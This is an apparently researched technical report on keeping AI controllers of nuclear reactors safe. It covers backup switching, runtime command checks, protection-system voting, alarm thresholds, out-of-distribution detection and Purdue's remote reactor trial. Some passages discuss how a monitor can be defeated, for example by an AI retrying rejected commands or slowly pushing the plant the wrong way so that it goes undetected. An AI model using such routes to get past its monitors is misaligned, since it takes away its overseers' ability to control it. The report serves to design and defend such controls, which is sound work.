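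Auto GCAS does not act if one of its supporting systems has failed, because a pilot is still flying the aircraft. In a reactor, by contrast, the backup should take over if the monitor loses its sensor data or stops receiving regular signals from the AI controller, because the monitor can then no longer show that the AI is safe.

### Giving control back to the AI

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in charge permanently after a switch. Later designs let the AI resume control, which can cause rapid switching between the two. In the earlier example, the backup might lower power to 102.4 percent and return control to the AI, which could bring power back to 102.5 percent in 0.2 seconds. Each switch may move the rods, so repeated switching would wear out their drives and disturb the plant.

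The simplest way to prevent repeated switching is to set the two thresholds apart, for instance by handing over at 102.5 percent and returning control only below 100.5. Phan and colleagues propose a more direct test: simulate the AI controller for a set time and return control only if it would not trigger another switch. They note that the return rule does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps running either way.

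After a switch to the backup controller, the plant owner should ask why it happened. If a grid disturbance pushed the plant toward a limit, an automatic return to the AI is reasonable. If the AI issued a bad command in calm conditions, the backup should stay in control until engineers have found the cause. Hobbs and colleagues call this second kind of switch latched, because it stays in position until a separate condition releases it.

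Phan and colleagues instead retrain the AI while the backup is in control. Their experiments also show how a safety switch can interfere with training. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the AI on the replacement. The resulting controllers issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers penalized for their own unrecoverable commands issued none. Even so, a nuclear plant should test a retrained controller offline before giving it control again.

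### When the backup is itself unverified

Verifying a backup controller can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that works with an unverified backup. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the AI's next command and ends with the plant in a safe state. A decision program checks the sequence by simulation. If the sequence passes, the program stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the plant follows the rest of the last sequence that passed.

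Mehmood and colleagues prove that this system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The proof requires that the starting sequence is safe and that the decision program never accepts an unsafe one. The program needs an accurate plant model to meet that second condition. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the checks the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

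The method suits a reactor less well than a car, because each stored sequence must remain safe with its last command repeated indefinitely. A car can stop at the roadside, but if a reactor's rods are held still after a power reduction, its conditions keep changing as xenon builds up and then decays. The sequence would have to end in a shutdown with separate cooling, or in a handover to an ordinary controller that keeps adjusting the rods. With a handover, the plant would still need a verified backup.

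If the backup is unverified, safety depends on the check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety claim can rest on the check alone, regardless of which AI issues the commands. The AI must have no other route to the actuators, and the check must define a set of permitted commands that contains no unsafe ones. Testing commands one at a time gives weaker assurance if the AI may try again after a rejection. If a check wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40 percent over 10 unsafe commands and 92 percent over 50. A reactor's monitor should therefore limit retries and hand over to the backup after repeated rejections.

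Wan and colleagues also show that poor measurements limit any check. For example, a command may be safe in one plant condition and unsafe in another that produces nearly the same sensor readings. If the readings are so similar that no check's acceptance rate can differ by more than 10 percentage points between the two conditions, a check that accepts the command 5 percent of the time in the unsafe condition can accept it at most 15 percent of the time in the safe one, and only better measurements can raise that limit.

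### The protection system as the last fallback

The protection system has to work even if the AI controller, monitor and backup all fail. The voting rule for its channels balances missed trips against false ones. The table assumes that channels fail independently, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real demand and the same chance of giving a false signal.

| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
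|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 2 | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | About 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |

The two-of-four rule also allows for maintenance. If one channel is out of service and another fails, the remaining two can still trip the reactor.

Adding channels alone does not get real systems to 1 in 250,000, because some faults affect every channel. If 1 in 100 channel failures came from a cause that disabled all four, the chance of a missed trip would rise to about 1 in 10,000. *GURU* identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main concern of this kind.

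According to the NRC's summary of Criterion 24, the separation rule, if a component shared by the control and protection systems fails or is out of service, the remaining system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls. An AI controller may therefore receive copies of the protection system's measurements through a one-way link, but it should not be able to change the system's setpoints or bypass its channels.

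### Why a poor controller still matters

Even a very reliable protection system fails occasionally, so it matters how often the plant needs it. The expected number of unprotected events a year is the number of demands multiplied by the chance of failure per demand. With a chance of 1 in 10,000:

- 2 demands a year give 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 unprotected events a year, or one in 5,000 years.
- 20 demands a year give 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002, or one in 500 years.

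Across the 94 US reactors, this is the difference between one unprotected event in about 53 years and one in about 5 years. Operators or a separate shutdown system may still stop the reactor, so an unprotected event is not necessarily an accident. But a controller that causes ten times as many demands on the protection system cancels out a tenfold improvement in that system.

A backup controller can recover most of this loss. If 18 of the 20 demands came from the AI and the backup prevented 90 percent of those, 3.8 demands and 0.00038 unprotected events would remain each year. These figures hold only if the protection system is equally reliable in every event, and it may be less reliable if the AI takes the plant into unusual states.

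### What a trip costs and leaves undone

After a successful trip, the plant must still remove decay heat, which starts at more than 200 megawatts in a reactor the size of the AP1000. Engineers design thick metal parts to withstand only a limited number of the sudden temperature changes that trips cause. The grid also loses about 1,100 megawatts of electricity at once, and many plants rely on it to power their cooling pumps.

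Xenon can then delay the restart. It forms mainly from iodine-135, which has a half-life of about 6.6 hours, and neutrons destroy much of the xenon while the reactor is running. After a trip, the iodine keeps decaying but few neutrons remain, so xenon builds up for roughly 8 to 10 hours. A core near the end of its fuel cycle may not have enough spare reactivity to overcome the xenon, so operators may have to wait a day or more.

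A staged power reduction avoids much of this. During an eight-minute ramp from 100 to 60 percent power, the turbine keeps running and heat leaves by the normal route. Xenon still rises, but less than after a shutdown. Six hours at 60 percent would reduce output by about 2,600 megawatt-hours, compared with about 26,000 for a day's shutdown.

A staged reduction is slow and needs working control equipment, whereas a trip takes seconds and needs only gravity once the current is off. A staged reduction is therefore a good response when the AI controller has become unreliable but the plant is still well within its limits, and a bad one when the fuel is close to damage. The sensible order is to hand over to the backup, reduce power if the backup cannot restore a normal margin, and let the protection system trip the reactor at its usual setpoint whatever stage the reduction has reached.

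### Using AI safely when the AI is not safe

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that engineers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. As software, a safety-critical AI would need the same assurance as other safety-critical software. Testing alone can't provide that, and engineers can't formally verify large neural networks. They would have to use simpler AI or restrict it heavily, which would lose much of the benefit. But plant owners usually want AI for better performance, not for safety, so conventional equipment can be relied on for safety instead. In a car, for example, AI can run the adaptive cruise control because a separate, simpler system prevents collisions.

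Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, consider two designs. In the first, the system already has an independent safety function, as a nuclear plant does. The AI is added alongside the existing controller, and in each control cycle a monitor selects which of the two controls the plant next. The monitor checks the plant's state rather than the AI's output, which gives the AI the most freedom. For safety, the owner only has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function.

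The second design has no independent safety function, so the owner must prove three claims:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over before the system becomes unsafe.
- The existing controller can then keep the system safe.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the existing controller fail.

Whether this is feasible depends on how quickly the system can change. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first design.

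They acknowledge that unexpected AI behaviour will probably trigger the safety function. They treat these spurious trips as a reliability problem, which needs less rigorous assurance than a safety problem, and don't estimate how many to expect. The argument is weak here because they write that safety in the first design "will be as before", but the demand calculation shows that this is true only if the number of trips does not change. The safety claim therefore depends partly on the monitor and the existing controller, even when the protection system is independent.

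They also think the AI could keep learning during operation, because the safety argument treats it as a black box. The same objection applies, since an update could leave the protection system unchanged and still double the number of demands on it. The proposal remains a good basis for nuclear plants if the owner sets a maximum rate of trips and handovers, counts them after each update, and returns to the ordinary controller if the AI exceeds that rate.

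In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), from the same institute, applies the idea to nuclear plants. Bye agrees that the safety claim may rest on traditional systems, but concludes that AI in the control loop still needs human oversight.

### AI inside the protection system

Winther and Fredriksen's argument does not cover an AI that is itself part of the safety function. Bye writes that this area does not seem ready for AI, and notes that the nuclear industry has been wary of even conventional digital equipment there. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes AI technology overall as relatively immature.

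If a plant did use AI in this role, the most important choice would be whether the AI could only add a reason to trip or could also veto a trip. Suppose the conventional system misses 1 in 10,000 necessary trips, while the AI misses 1 in 10 when it looks for reasons to trip and wrongly vetoes 1 in 100.

| Design | Missed trips per demand | Effect on false trips |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional system alone | 1 in 10,000 | None |
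| AI may add a trip | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | More |
| AI may veto a trip | About 1 in 100 | Fewer |

An AI that can only add trips cannot make missed trips more likely, however poorly it performs, provided that its equipment cannot disable the conventional channels. If its failures are independent of failures in those channels, it makes missed trips ten times rarer. An AI that can veto trips makes missed trips about a hundred times more common. To avoid more than doubling them, it would have to be as reliable as the conventional system, wrongly vetoing a trip in no more than 1 in 10,000 real demands.

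The main drawback of the add-only design is false trips. An AI that checks the plant every second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one in a million gave a false alarm, the reactor would trip about 32 times a year. Limiting this to one false trip in ten years would require no more than one false alarm in 315 million checks. Requiring an alarm to last several seconds before it trips the reactor would help. False signals can also be a safety problem. In a risk model of a fictitious protection system, the Finnish research centre VTT found that detected hardware failures mattered only because they could falsely switch off safety functions and start an event.

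A plant could let the AI request a staged power reduction instead of a trip, so that a false alarm would lower the reactor's output but not shut it down.

Letting the AI veto false trips caused by a faulty sensor would add little, because two-of-four voting already prevents a single faulty sensor from tripping the reactor. If the AI can recognise a faulty sensor, it could more safely warn technicians that the channel is drifting, which gives them time to repair it before a second one fails.

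In a pressurised water reactor, current through electromagnets holds up the control rods. An add-only AI needs just one more switch that can cut this current, while an AI with a veto would need a way to keep it flowing after the protection system had tried to cut it.

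## Alarms on the approach to a limit

Command checks, backup controllers and trips act automatically, but an alarm needs someone to respond. Its value therefore depends on whether that person has enough time to act and good reason to believe it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes alarms as signals of a problem that requires operator action. Siemens (2021) adds that engineers should not set up an alarm if the operator has nothing to do when it sounds. The word "alert" covers both alarms and warnings that go to another program, such as the switch that hands control to the backup.

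### Thresholds, rates and time to limit

The simplest alarm sounds when a value passes a fixed threshold. If a coolant temperature must stay below 320°C, engineers might set the alarm at 310°C. This gives 100 minutes of warning if the temperature rises by 0.1°C a minute, but only 2 minutes if it rises by 5°C a minute.

A rate-of-change alert sounds when a value moves too fast, even if it is still far from its limit. It catches sudden faults early but misses a slow drift. It is also sensitive to noise. Two readings taken a second apart, each wrong by 0.1°C in opposite directions, can look like a rise of 12°C a minute in a steady plant. Engineers can reduce this effect by calculating the rate over a longer period, but the alert then comes later.

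A third kind of alert uses the predicted time to the limit, which is the margin divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. If the temperature is 10°C below its limit and rising by 0.5°C a minute, the predicted time is 20 minutes. Operators can compare this with the time they need to respond.

The division assumes a constant rate. If the rise starts at 0.5°C a minute and speeds up by 0.1°C a minute every minute, the temperature covers the 10 degrees in 10 minutes, not 20. A forecast from a plant model, like the one a reference governor makes, can account for a changing rate. Time to limit is infinite for a plant that holds steady just below a limit, so engineers also need a fixed threshold.

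### Setting the threshold

If an alarm is set at 310°C, a temperature that hovers around that value can set it off dozens of times an hour. A deadband prevents this by letting the alarm clear only when the temperature falls to a lower value, such as 309°C. A delay also helps. If the alarm sounds only after the temperature has stayed above 310°C for 10 seconds, one bad reading won't set it off. Siemens lists alarms that chatter or vanish quickly among the reasons operators ignore alarms.

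A delay uses up margin, though. A temperature changing at 0.5°C a minute moves less than 0.1°C in 10 seconds. Reactor power can change much faster: at the 2 percentage points a second in the earlier setpoint illustration, it would move 20 points in 10 seconds, more than the distance from full power to the trip. Alarms on fast variables can therefore have only very short delays.

The threshold itself depends on how long a response takes. The operator has to notice the alarm, find the cause, choose an action and carry it out. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering points out that some of these steps have to happen one after another. The plant then needs time to react. This gives:

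alarm threshold = limit − (fastest expected rate × total response time) − measurement error

Suppose the coolant's temperature limit is 320°C and its temperature rises by at most 0.5°C a minute. If operators need 9 minutes to respond, the coolant takes another 5 minutes to react, and measurement error is 1°C, the alarm should sound at 320 − (0.5 × 14) − 1 = 312°C.

If an AI controller could raise the temperature by 2°C a minute, the alarm would have to sound at 291°C. That may be within the normal operating range, in which case the alarm would sound constantly. Engineers would then have to limit how fast the controller can change the temperature, or make the response automatic. They should therefore recalculate alarm thresholds before the AI takes over.

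### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it sounds, if real events are rare. Suppose a plant approaches a limit once in 1,000 hours. A detector catches 99 percent of these approaches and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in every other hour. Over 1,000 hours it gives an average of 0.99 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones. The share of true alarms is:

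0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9 percent

The table shows how changes to the detector affect this share.

| Detector | True alarms per 1,000 hours | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, 1% false an hour | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, 1% false an hour | 1.00 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false an hour | 0.90 | 1.00 | 47% |
| Catches 99%, 0.1% false an hour | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
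| Two of the original detectors must agree | 0.98 | 0.10 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching the last 1 percent of approaches barely changes it. Requiring two detectors to agree works best here, but only because the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. That assumption may well fail if both detectors read the same noisy sensor.

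A false-alarm rate of 1 percent an hour is already hard to meet, since a detector that checks the plant every second can give only one false alarm in about 360,000 checks. Few operators would mind one such detector, which would give a false alarm about every four days, but a hundred of them would together produce one every hour on average.

Operators who know that ten out of eleven alarms are false will sensibly check other instruments before they act. These checks use up some of the warning time, so the response time in the threshold formula should include them.

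Engineers also can't take the false-alarm rate from a simulation. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility, and found that a detector's alarm rate on one did not carry over to the other.

### Alarm floods and Three Mile Island

Three widely used guides, EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, cover alarm rates in industrial plants. According to Chemical Engineering, the guides' limit for what an operator can manage over the long term is an average of 12 new alarms an hour. The magazine considers half that rate, about 150 alarms a day, likely to be acceptable. The guides' targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. But ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* notes that accident investigators such as the US Chemical Safety Board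 use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark.

A hundred alarms in a day averages only about four an hour, but nobody can deal with them if they all sound within ten minutes. Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Typical targets published by Emerson, a supplier of control systems, limit floods to less than 1 percent of the time. That is still up to 14 minutes a day, and floods usually come during disturbances, when operators most need the alarms.

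The best-known case of alarms overwhelming operators is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open after the reactor tripped, letting coolant escape. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Without recognising the leak, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The NRC then began to include human-factors design in its rules and required plants to have simulators for training and testing operators, as *Novices as models of expert operators* recounts.

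Many of the alarms in that flood were genuine consequences of the same few faults, so better detectors alone would not have prevented it. An AI controller could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Within a minute, one failed sensor might lead to an alert about unfamiliar inputs, an alert about a wrong forecast, and a series of rejected commands. It would be better to combine these into one message that states which controller is in charge and what the operators need to do.

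### Comparing the plant with the forecast

Alerts about the AI controller itself, such as those from a discrepancy check, can sound while every plant variable is still normal.

An early nuclear example is NAMAC, the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, which recommends actions to operators. Lin, Athe and colleagues tested it on a simulation of EBR-II, a sodium-cooled experimental reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994 (*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, 2021). In each test one of the two main coolant pumps partly or completely failed, and NAMAC recommended when and how far to speed up the other.

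One learned model estimated the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel, which the plant's sensors do not measure. Another forecast the effect of each possible pump command, and a scoring rule chose the best. In the main demonstration, the discrepancy checker then compared the forecast with the simulated plant 100 and 200 seconds into the run. It calculated:

discrepancy = root-mean-square forecast error / starting value

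It did this separately for core power and fuel temperature. If either result exceeded 10 percent, the checker sent a scram command.

Both discrepancies stayed below 1 percent in that demonstration. Lin and colleagues then simulated 46 other pump faults. The discrepancy exceeded 10 percent in three cases, and in all three the faulty pump lost its torque completely and very quickly. The check responded correctly, since those were among the conditions in which NAMAC's forecasts were worst.

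The team chose the 10 percent error limit only for demonstration, and it looks too loose. The fuel's normal temperature was 600°C and its operating limit was 685°C, a margin of 85 degrees. Ten percent of 600 is 60 degrees, so the checker would have accepted a forecast that was wrong by 59 degrees. Setting the error limit as a share of the margin would be safer; a tenth, for instance, would allow an error of 8.5 degrees.

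The test was also easier than operating in a real plant would be. The "actual" fuel temperature used to check the forecast came from a learned model too, so both could be wrong in the same way. The simulator that stood in for the reactor had also produced the training data, and it paused while NAMAC computed its recommendation.

A later version uses the error at each check instead of an average over time (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024, *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*). Averaging can hide a recent change. If a forecast is perfect for 90 seconds and then wrong by 60 degrees for 10 seconds, its root-mean-square error over the 100 seconds is only 19 degrees. But noise affects a single reading more than an average.

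In 2024, researchers also tried using the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as NAMAC's discrepancy checker. They gave the models a small file of rules and background information. The models were meant to alert operators to situations outside NAMAC's scope and answer the operators' questions. The researchers called this a preliminary feasibility study and recommended extensive testing and reliability analysis. A language model seems a poor choice for the check itself, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare two numbers with a limit and give the same answer every time. It could be more useful for explaining alerts to operators.

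### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A discrepancy appears only after the AI has acted, but a check for inputs unlike the training data can give an earlier warning. Forecasts can be less accurate on such inputs. The error in NAMAC's fuel temperature forecasts was 1.7°C on data similar to its training data, but 4.4°C on data that the team had sampled differently.

Wang and colleagues added such a check to NAMAC. The check estimates the diagnostic model's uncertainty due to gaps in its training data. If that uncertainty is above a threshold when the discrepancy checker runs, the checker issues a scram command, on the assumption that NAMAC can no longer be trusted.

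*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) reports error rates for a newer method, SCOPE. SCOPE converts each five-minute window of sensor readings into a point, and training places windows from the same kind of accident close together. A new run counts as unfamiliar if the distance from any of its points to the nearest training points exceeds a threshold. The researcher scored 142 more runs of familiar accidents and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of such runs should exceed it.

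The researcher trained SCOPE on four kinds of simulated accident and tested it on others. With a false-alarm target of 5 percent, it wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of familiar runs and correctly flagged about 83 percent of unfamiliar ones. It caught nearly every run in four of the five main unfamiliar groups, including control rod withdrawal. In the fifth, slow dilution of the boron in the coolant, it caught only 8.8 percent, because the plant changes so gradually that most time windows still look familiar. An AI controller that slowly pushed the plant the wrong way might escape detection for the same reason.

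SCOPE reached 0.884 on a standard measure of how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of seven other methods reached 0.820.

The method's statistical guarantee covers false alarms but not missed ones. A stricter false-alarm target can also disable the alert if there are too few calibration runs. For a 1 percent target with its usual safety margin, the method needed about 222 runs. With only 142, it set the threshold so high that nothing could exceed it. The 3.8 percent is a rate per accident, not per hour, because SCOPE is meant to start only after a trip or another alarm. It is therefore little help in estimating how often the program would give false alarms if it ran continuously beside an AI controller.

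*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that imitates a slower, established simulation code and forecasts 72 hours of a severe accident. If a forecast is too far from the training data, the established code runs the case instead. In a test on 550 accidents, this check sent 63 percent to the established code, including all 18 for which the model's forecast was worse than simply predicting the average value.

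Only 18 of the 348 flagged forecasts, or 5 percent, were that bad. An operator would soon stop believing an alarm that was wrong so often, but here a false alert only uses computing time. Jeong and colleagues say that the distance is not a safety gate. About 9 percent of the forecasts that passed the distance check still failed at least one engineering check on the core exit temperature.

### Disagreement between models and rising interventions

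Engineers can also run several forecast models at once and sound an alert when their predictions differ too much. If two models predict a temperature rise of 1°C and a third predicts 4°C, at least one is wrong, and the alert can sound before anyone knows which. This works only if the models can fail in different ways, so a learned model is better paired with a physics model than with a second learned model trained on the same simulator.

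The number of commands that the guardrails reject is another useful signal. At the rate in the Paris-Saclay and Framatome tests on familiar demand, a command check would reject about 16 of every 1,000 decisions. If rejections were independent, the standard deviation would be about √16 = 4, so 28 rejections in 1,000 decisions would be three standard deviations above the average and worth investigating. But one difficult manoeuvre can cause many rejections in a row, so engineers should count separate episodes instead.

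A rising count may mean that the fuel has aged, a sensor has drifted, demand has changed or an update has made the AI worse. The ordinary alarms may not sound, because the command check is still keeping the plant within its limits.

### What should follow an alert

The right response to an alert depends on how much time is left and whether the alert concerns the plant or the AI. If a temperature will reach its limit in three hours and the AI is working normally, advising the operators is enough. If the AI's forecasts have become unreliable while the plant is well within its limits, the backup controller should take over. If the plant will reach the limit before people can respond, the system has to act automatically.

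NAMAC's scram command seems too drastic a response to an unfamiliar state, because unusual conditions are not necessarily dangerous. If an alert only hands control to a backup, a false one does little harm, so engineers can make the detector sensitive. They need much stronger evidence before letting an alert shut down the reactor.

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how quickly people can be expected to respond. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for British inspectors, no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Protection against faster faults should start automatically. According to the guide, European regulators also use 30 minutes but count from the initial fault, while ONR counts from when the operators become aware of it. The guide also cites the IAEA's examples of suitable minimums, which are 30 minutes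 for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

These times apply to cautious analysis of the accidents a plant must be able to withstand. A plant owner may claim faster action with proper justification, but European regulators then expect clear written procedures that staff regularly practise in a full-scope simulator. For more realistic risk estimates, ONR accepts a best estimate of the response time.

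NRC's *Item B-17* traces the US criteria to 1978, when some plants relied on operators to switch over the emergency cooling after a pipe break, and the time available depended on the size of the break. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the standard ANS-58.8 now sets minimum response times and helps designers decide which actions must be automatic.

Under the 30-minute rule, a safety case could not rely on the operators in the example, who have only 20 minutes left. To give them 30 minutes at 0.5°C a minute, the alarm would have to sound 15°C before the limit. Operators can respond sooner to an alarm well inside the trip setpoint, and often will, but the owner should not need their quick response to show that the AI controller is safe.

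### How well people take over

Operators who rarely have to help an AI controller may be less prepared to do so. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skills.

A recent experiment supports part of this concern. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether its decisions were correct. The volunteers reacted more slowly when they had waited longer since the previous decision. But the longest wait was 92 seconds, so the experiment can't show how an operator would perform after weeks without intervening.

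The evidence from control rooms is less clear. According to a common theory, more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at handling automation failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, because they thought support for it "appears to be weak for complex work situations". A review for the NRC found that adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them, although the research was limited.

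The answer also affects staffing. Developers of small modular reactors often argue that more automation will allow fewer operators. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish regulator SSM, finds no reliable operating data to support this yet.

A plant owner could measure takeover time in a simulator by making the AI fail without warning after several uneventful hours and timing each crew from the alert to the correct action. The alarm threshold should be set for the slow crews. If 20 crews take 6 minutes on average but one takes 13, an alarm set for the average would come too late for that crew. Regular periods of manual control would probably also help crews keep their skills.

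Bye also suggests what he calls a "wild idea", an AI that randomly mixes good and bad advice so that operators have to stay alert. This might be a useful exercise in a simulator, but in a working plant it would add false alerts and could teach operators to dismiss good advice.

### AI that filters alarms

AI could also reduce alarm floods by hiding or grouping less important alarms. Bye suggests that even language models might do this, to supplement the operators' own analysis.

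The filter may hide an important alarm. Suppose 100 alarms sound in ten minutes and 5 of them are important. A filter hides 95 percent of the unimportant alarms and 2 percent of the important ones. The operators see about 10 alarms instead of 100, but there is about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that the filter has hidden at least one important alarm.

Filtering can also obscure the overall pattern of alarms. Bye notes that operators often use this pattern to judge the state of the plant. A filter that has learned which alarms are unimportant in familiar accidents may hide the ones that would reveal an unfamiliar accident.

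A safer filter would rank and group alarms without deleting any, and would always show those linked to a safety limit. Fixed rules can already do some of this, for example by hiding a "high temperature" alarm once the "very high temperature" alarm has sounded. The filter should also be separate from the AI controller. If one program did both jobs, the same mistake about the plant's state could lead it to issue a bad command and hide the resulting alarm.

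## Trials on a research reactor, fusion machines, data centres and chemical plants

Most results on guardrails for AI controllers come from simulations. Only a few learned controllers have run real equipment, nearly all of it less dangerous or much smaller than a power reactor. Interpreting each trial requires knowing what the AI could move and what would have stopped it, because success behind very strong guardrails is weak evidence that the controller itself works well.

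### Purdue's PUR-1 reactor

The PUR-1 reactor sits in a pool of water under Purdue University's campus in Indiana. Purdue's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* compares the reactor's output to that of about 10 microwave ovens. The university built it in 1962 and replaced its analog controls in 2019, which made it the only all-digital reactor that the NRC has licensed.

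In the first stage of the demonstration announced in July 2026, an ordinary automatic control loop adjusted the reactor's power remotely. In the second, the team added a reinforcement-learning model to the loop. According to Idaho National Laboratory, its computers in Idaho worked with a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia to calculate and send movement commands for an auxiliary rod in Indiana. The system reduced small fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand.

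The calculations used a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real reactor by live measurements. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin connects to the plant. The reactor's control system sends measurements out through a one-way link and accepts no commands in return. The twin can send commands only to a separate testbed, with its own controller and a single rod, in the reactor pool. The rod is a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium arm. Moving it displaces water, which slows neutrons, and so changes the reactivity slightly. Even a corrupted program connected this way can't reach the reactor's three control rods or its trip settings.

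This resembles the weak rod considered earlier as a physical restriction, so the rod's strength is an important number. To measure it, the Purdue team moved the rod in small steps and recorded how quickly the neutron flux changed, while an operator compensated to keep the reactor steady. They converted each change into reactivity with two formulas:

T = 1/ln(1 + c)

ρ = l/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

Here c is the fractional change in neutron flux per second, and T is the time power would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The reactivity is ρ, and l is the average lifetime of the neutrons that fission releases immediately. The sum covers six groups of delayed neutrons, where βᵢ is each group's share of all neutrons and λᵢ is its decay rate. In PUR-1 the six shares add up to 0.75 percent.

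For example, if the flux rises by 0.1 percent a second, the reactor period T is about 1,000 seconds, and power would take more than 11 minutes to double. With Purdue's values for the six groups of delayed neutrons, the reactivity is about 0.008 percent, roughly a hundredth of the delayed neutron fraction.

Theos and colleagues plot the rod's effect against its position and describe the changes as small. Beyond 30 centimetres, moving the rod further has so little effect that much of the measured change is detector error. A safety case would also have to show that the most reactivity the rod could add over its whole travel, including measurement error, is far below the delayed neutron fraction of 0.75 percent.

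The twin is less accurate than a guardrail would need. The team twice ran the reactor from zero to 10 percent power, up to 65 percent and back to zero. The twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2 percent on average. At 65 percent power, that error is 6 percentage points, as large as the gap between full power and the alarm in the earlier setpoint illustration. Theos and colleagues attribute the error mainly to errors in the control rods' measured strength and to small errors that accumulate from one model to the next. Readings of the auxiliary rod's position were also noisy because the ultrasonic sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the team moved the sensor and averaged its readings.

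Remote control also depends on the network. In separate tests, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took about 390 milliseconds on average. The reactor's data refresh every second, which leaves about 610 milliseconds for everything else. The calculations finished within that time, but the three-dimensional display of neutron flux sometimes did not.

If measurements stop arriving, a program called a Kalman filter keeps estimating the reactor's state from its model's predictions alone. An ordinary controller can use these estimates to keep working through a short interruption, but it would not detect a real disturbance until the data returned. A remotely controlled reactor therefore needs a limit on how long measurements can be missing before a local controller takes over.

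The same program raises an alarm when a measurement differs from the prediction by more than chance should explain. With the 5 percent false-alarm probability that Theos and colleagues use as an example, one check a second would give about 180 false alarms an hour. They can track the alarm rate over time to distinguish a brief setpoint change from a lasting fault.

Idaho National Laboratory gave no figures for the size of the power changes in the July demonstration, and the Purdue paper, which appeared in August, does not cover the run. Neither reports whether the learned model held power steadier than the ordinary loop did in the first stage. The team kept the reactor at steady power and did not report any approach to a limit, so the safety system had the "final say" but apparently did not have to intervene.

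PUR-1 also lacks most of the hazards that make a power reactor difficult to control. In an earlier experiment, its pool warmed by only about 0.2°C an hour. If its full power is about 10 kilowatts, roughly that of 10 microwave ovens, its decay heat just after a shutdown from full power would be 600 or 700 watts, compared with more than 200 megawatts in an AP1000. The temperature limits that reference governors enforce would hardly matter in such a reactor. The remote adjustment is therefore better evidence for the connections than for the controller, because it shows that a distant program can adjust a real reactor's power without access to the reactor's own control and safety equipment. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) notes that the work builds on a digital twin that the Idaho laboratory and Idaho State University demonstrated in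 2023.

### Purdue's semi-autonomous design

A separately funded Purdue project puts more of the guardrails inside the decision process. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a program that works in five steps:

1. Learned classifiers identify what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or holding power, and look for abnormal readings.
2. Fixed rules limit which control actions are available.
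3. A neural network forecasts what would happen after each remaining action.
4. The program rules out every action whose forecast exceeds a safety constraint.
5. A set of graded rules, known as fuzzy logic, scores the others, and the program chooses the highest score.

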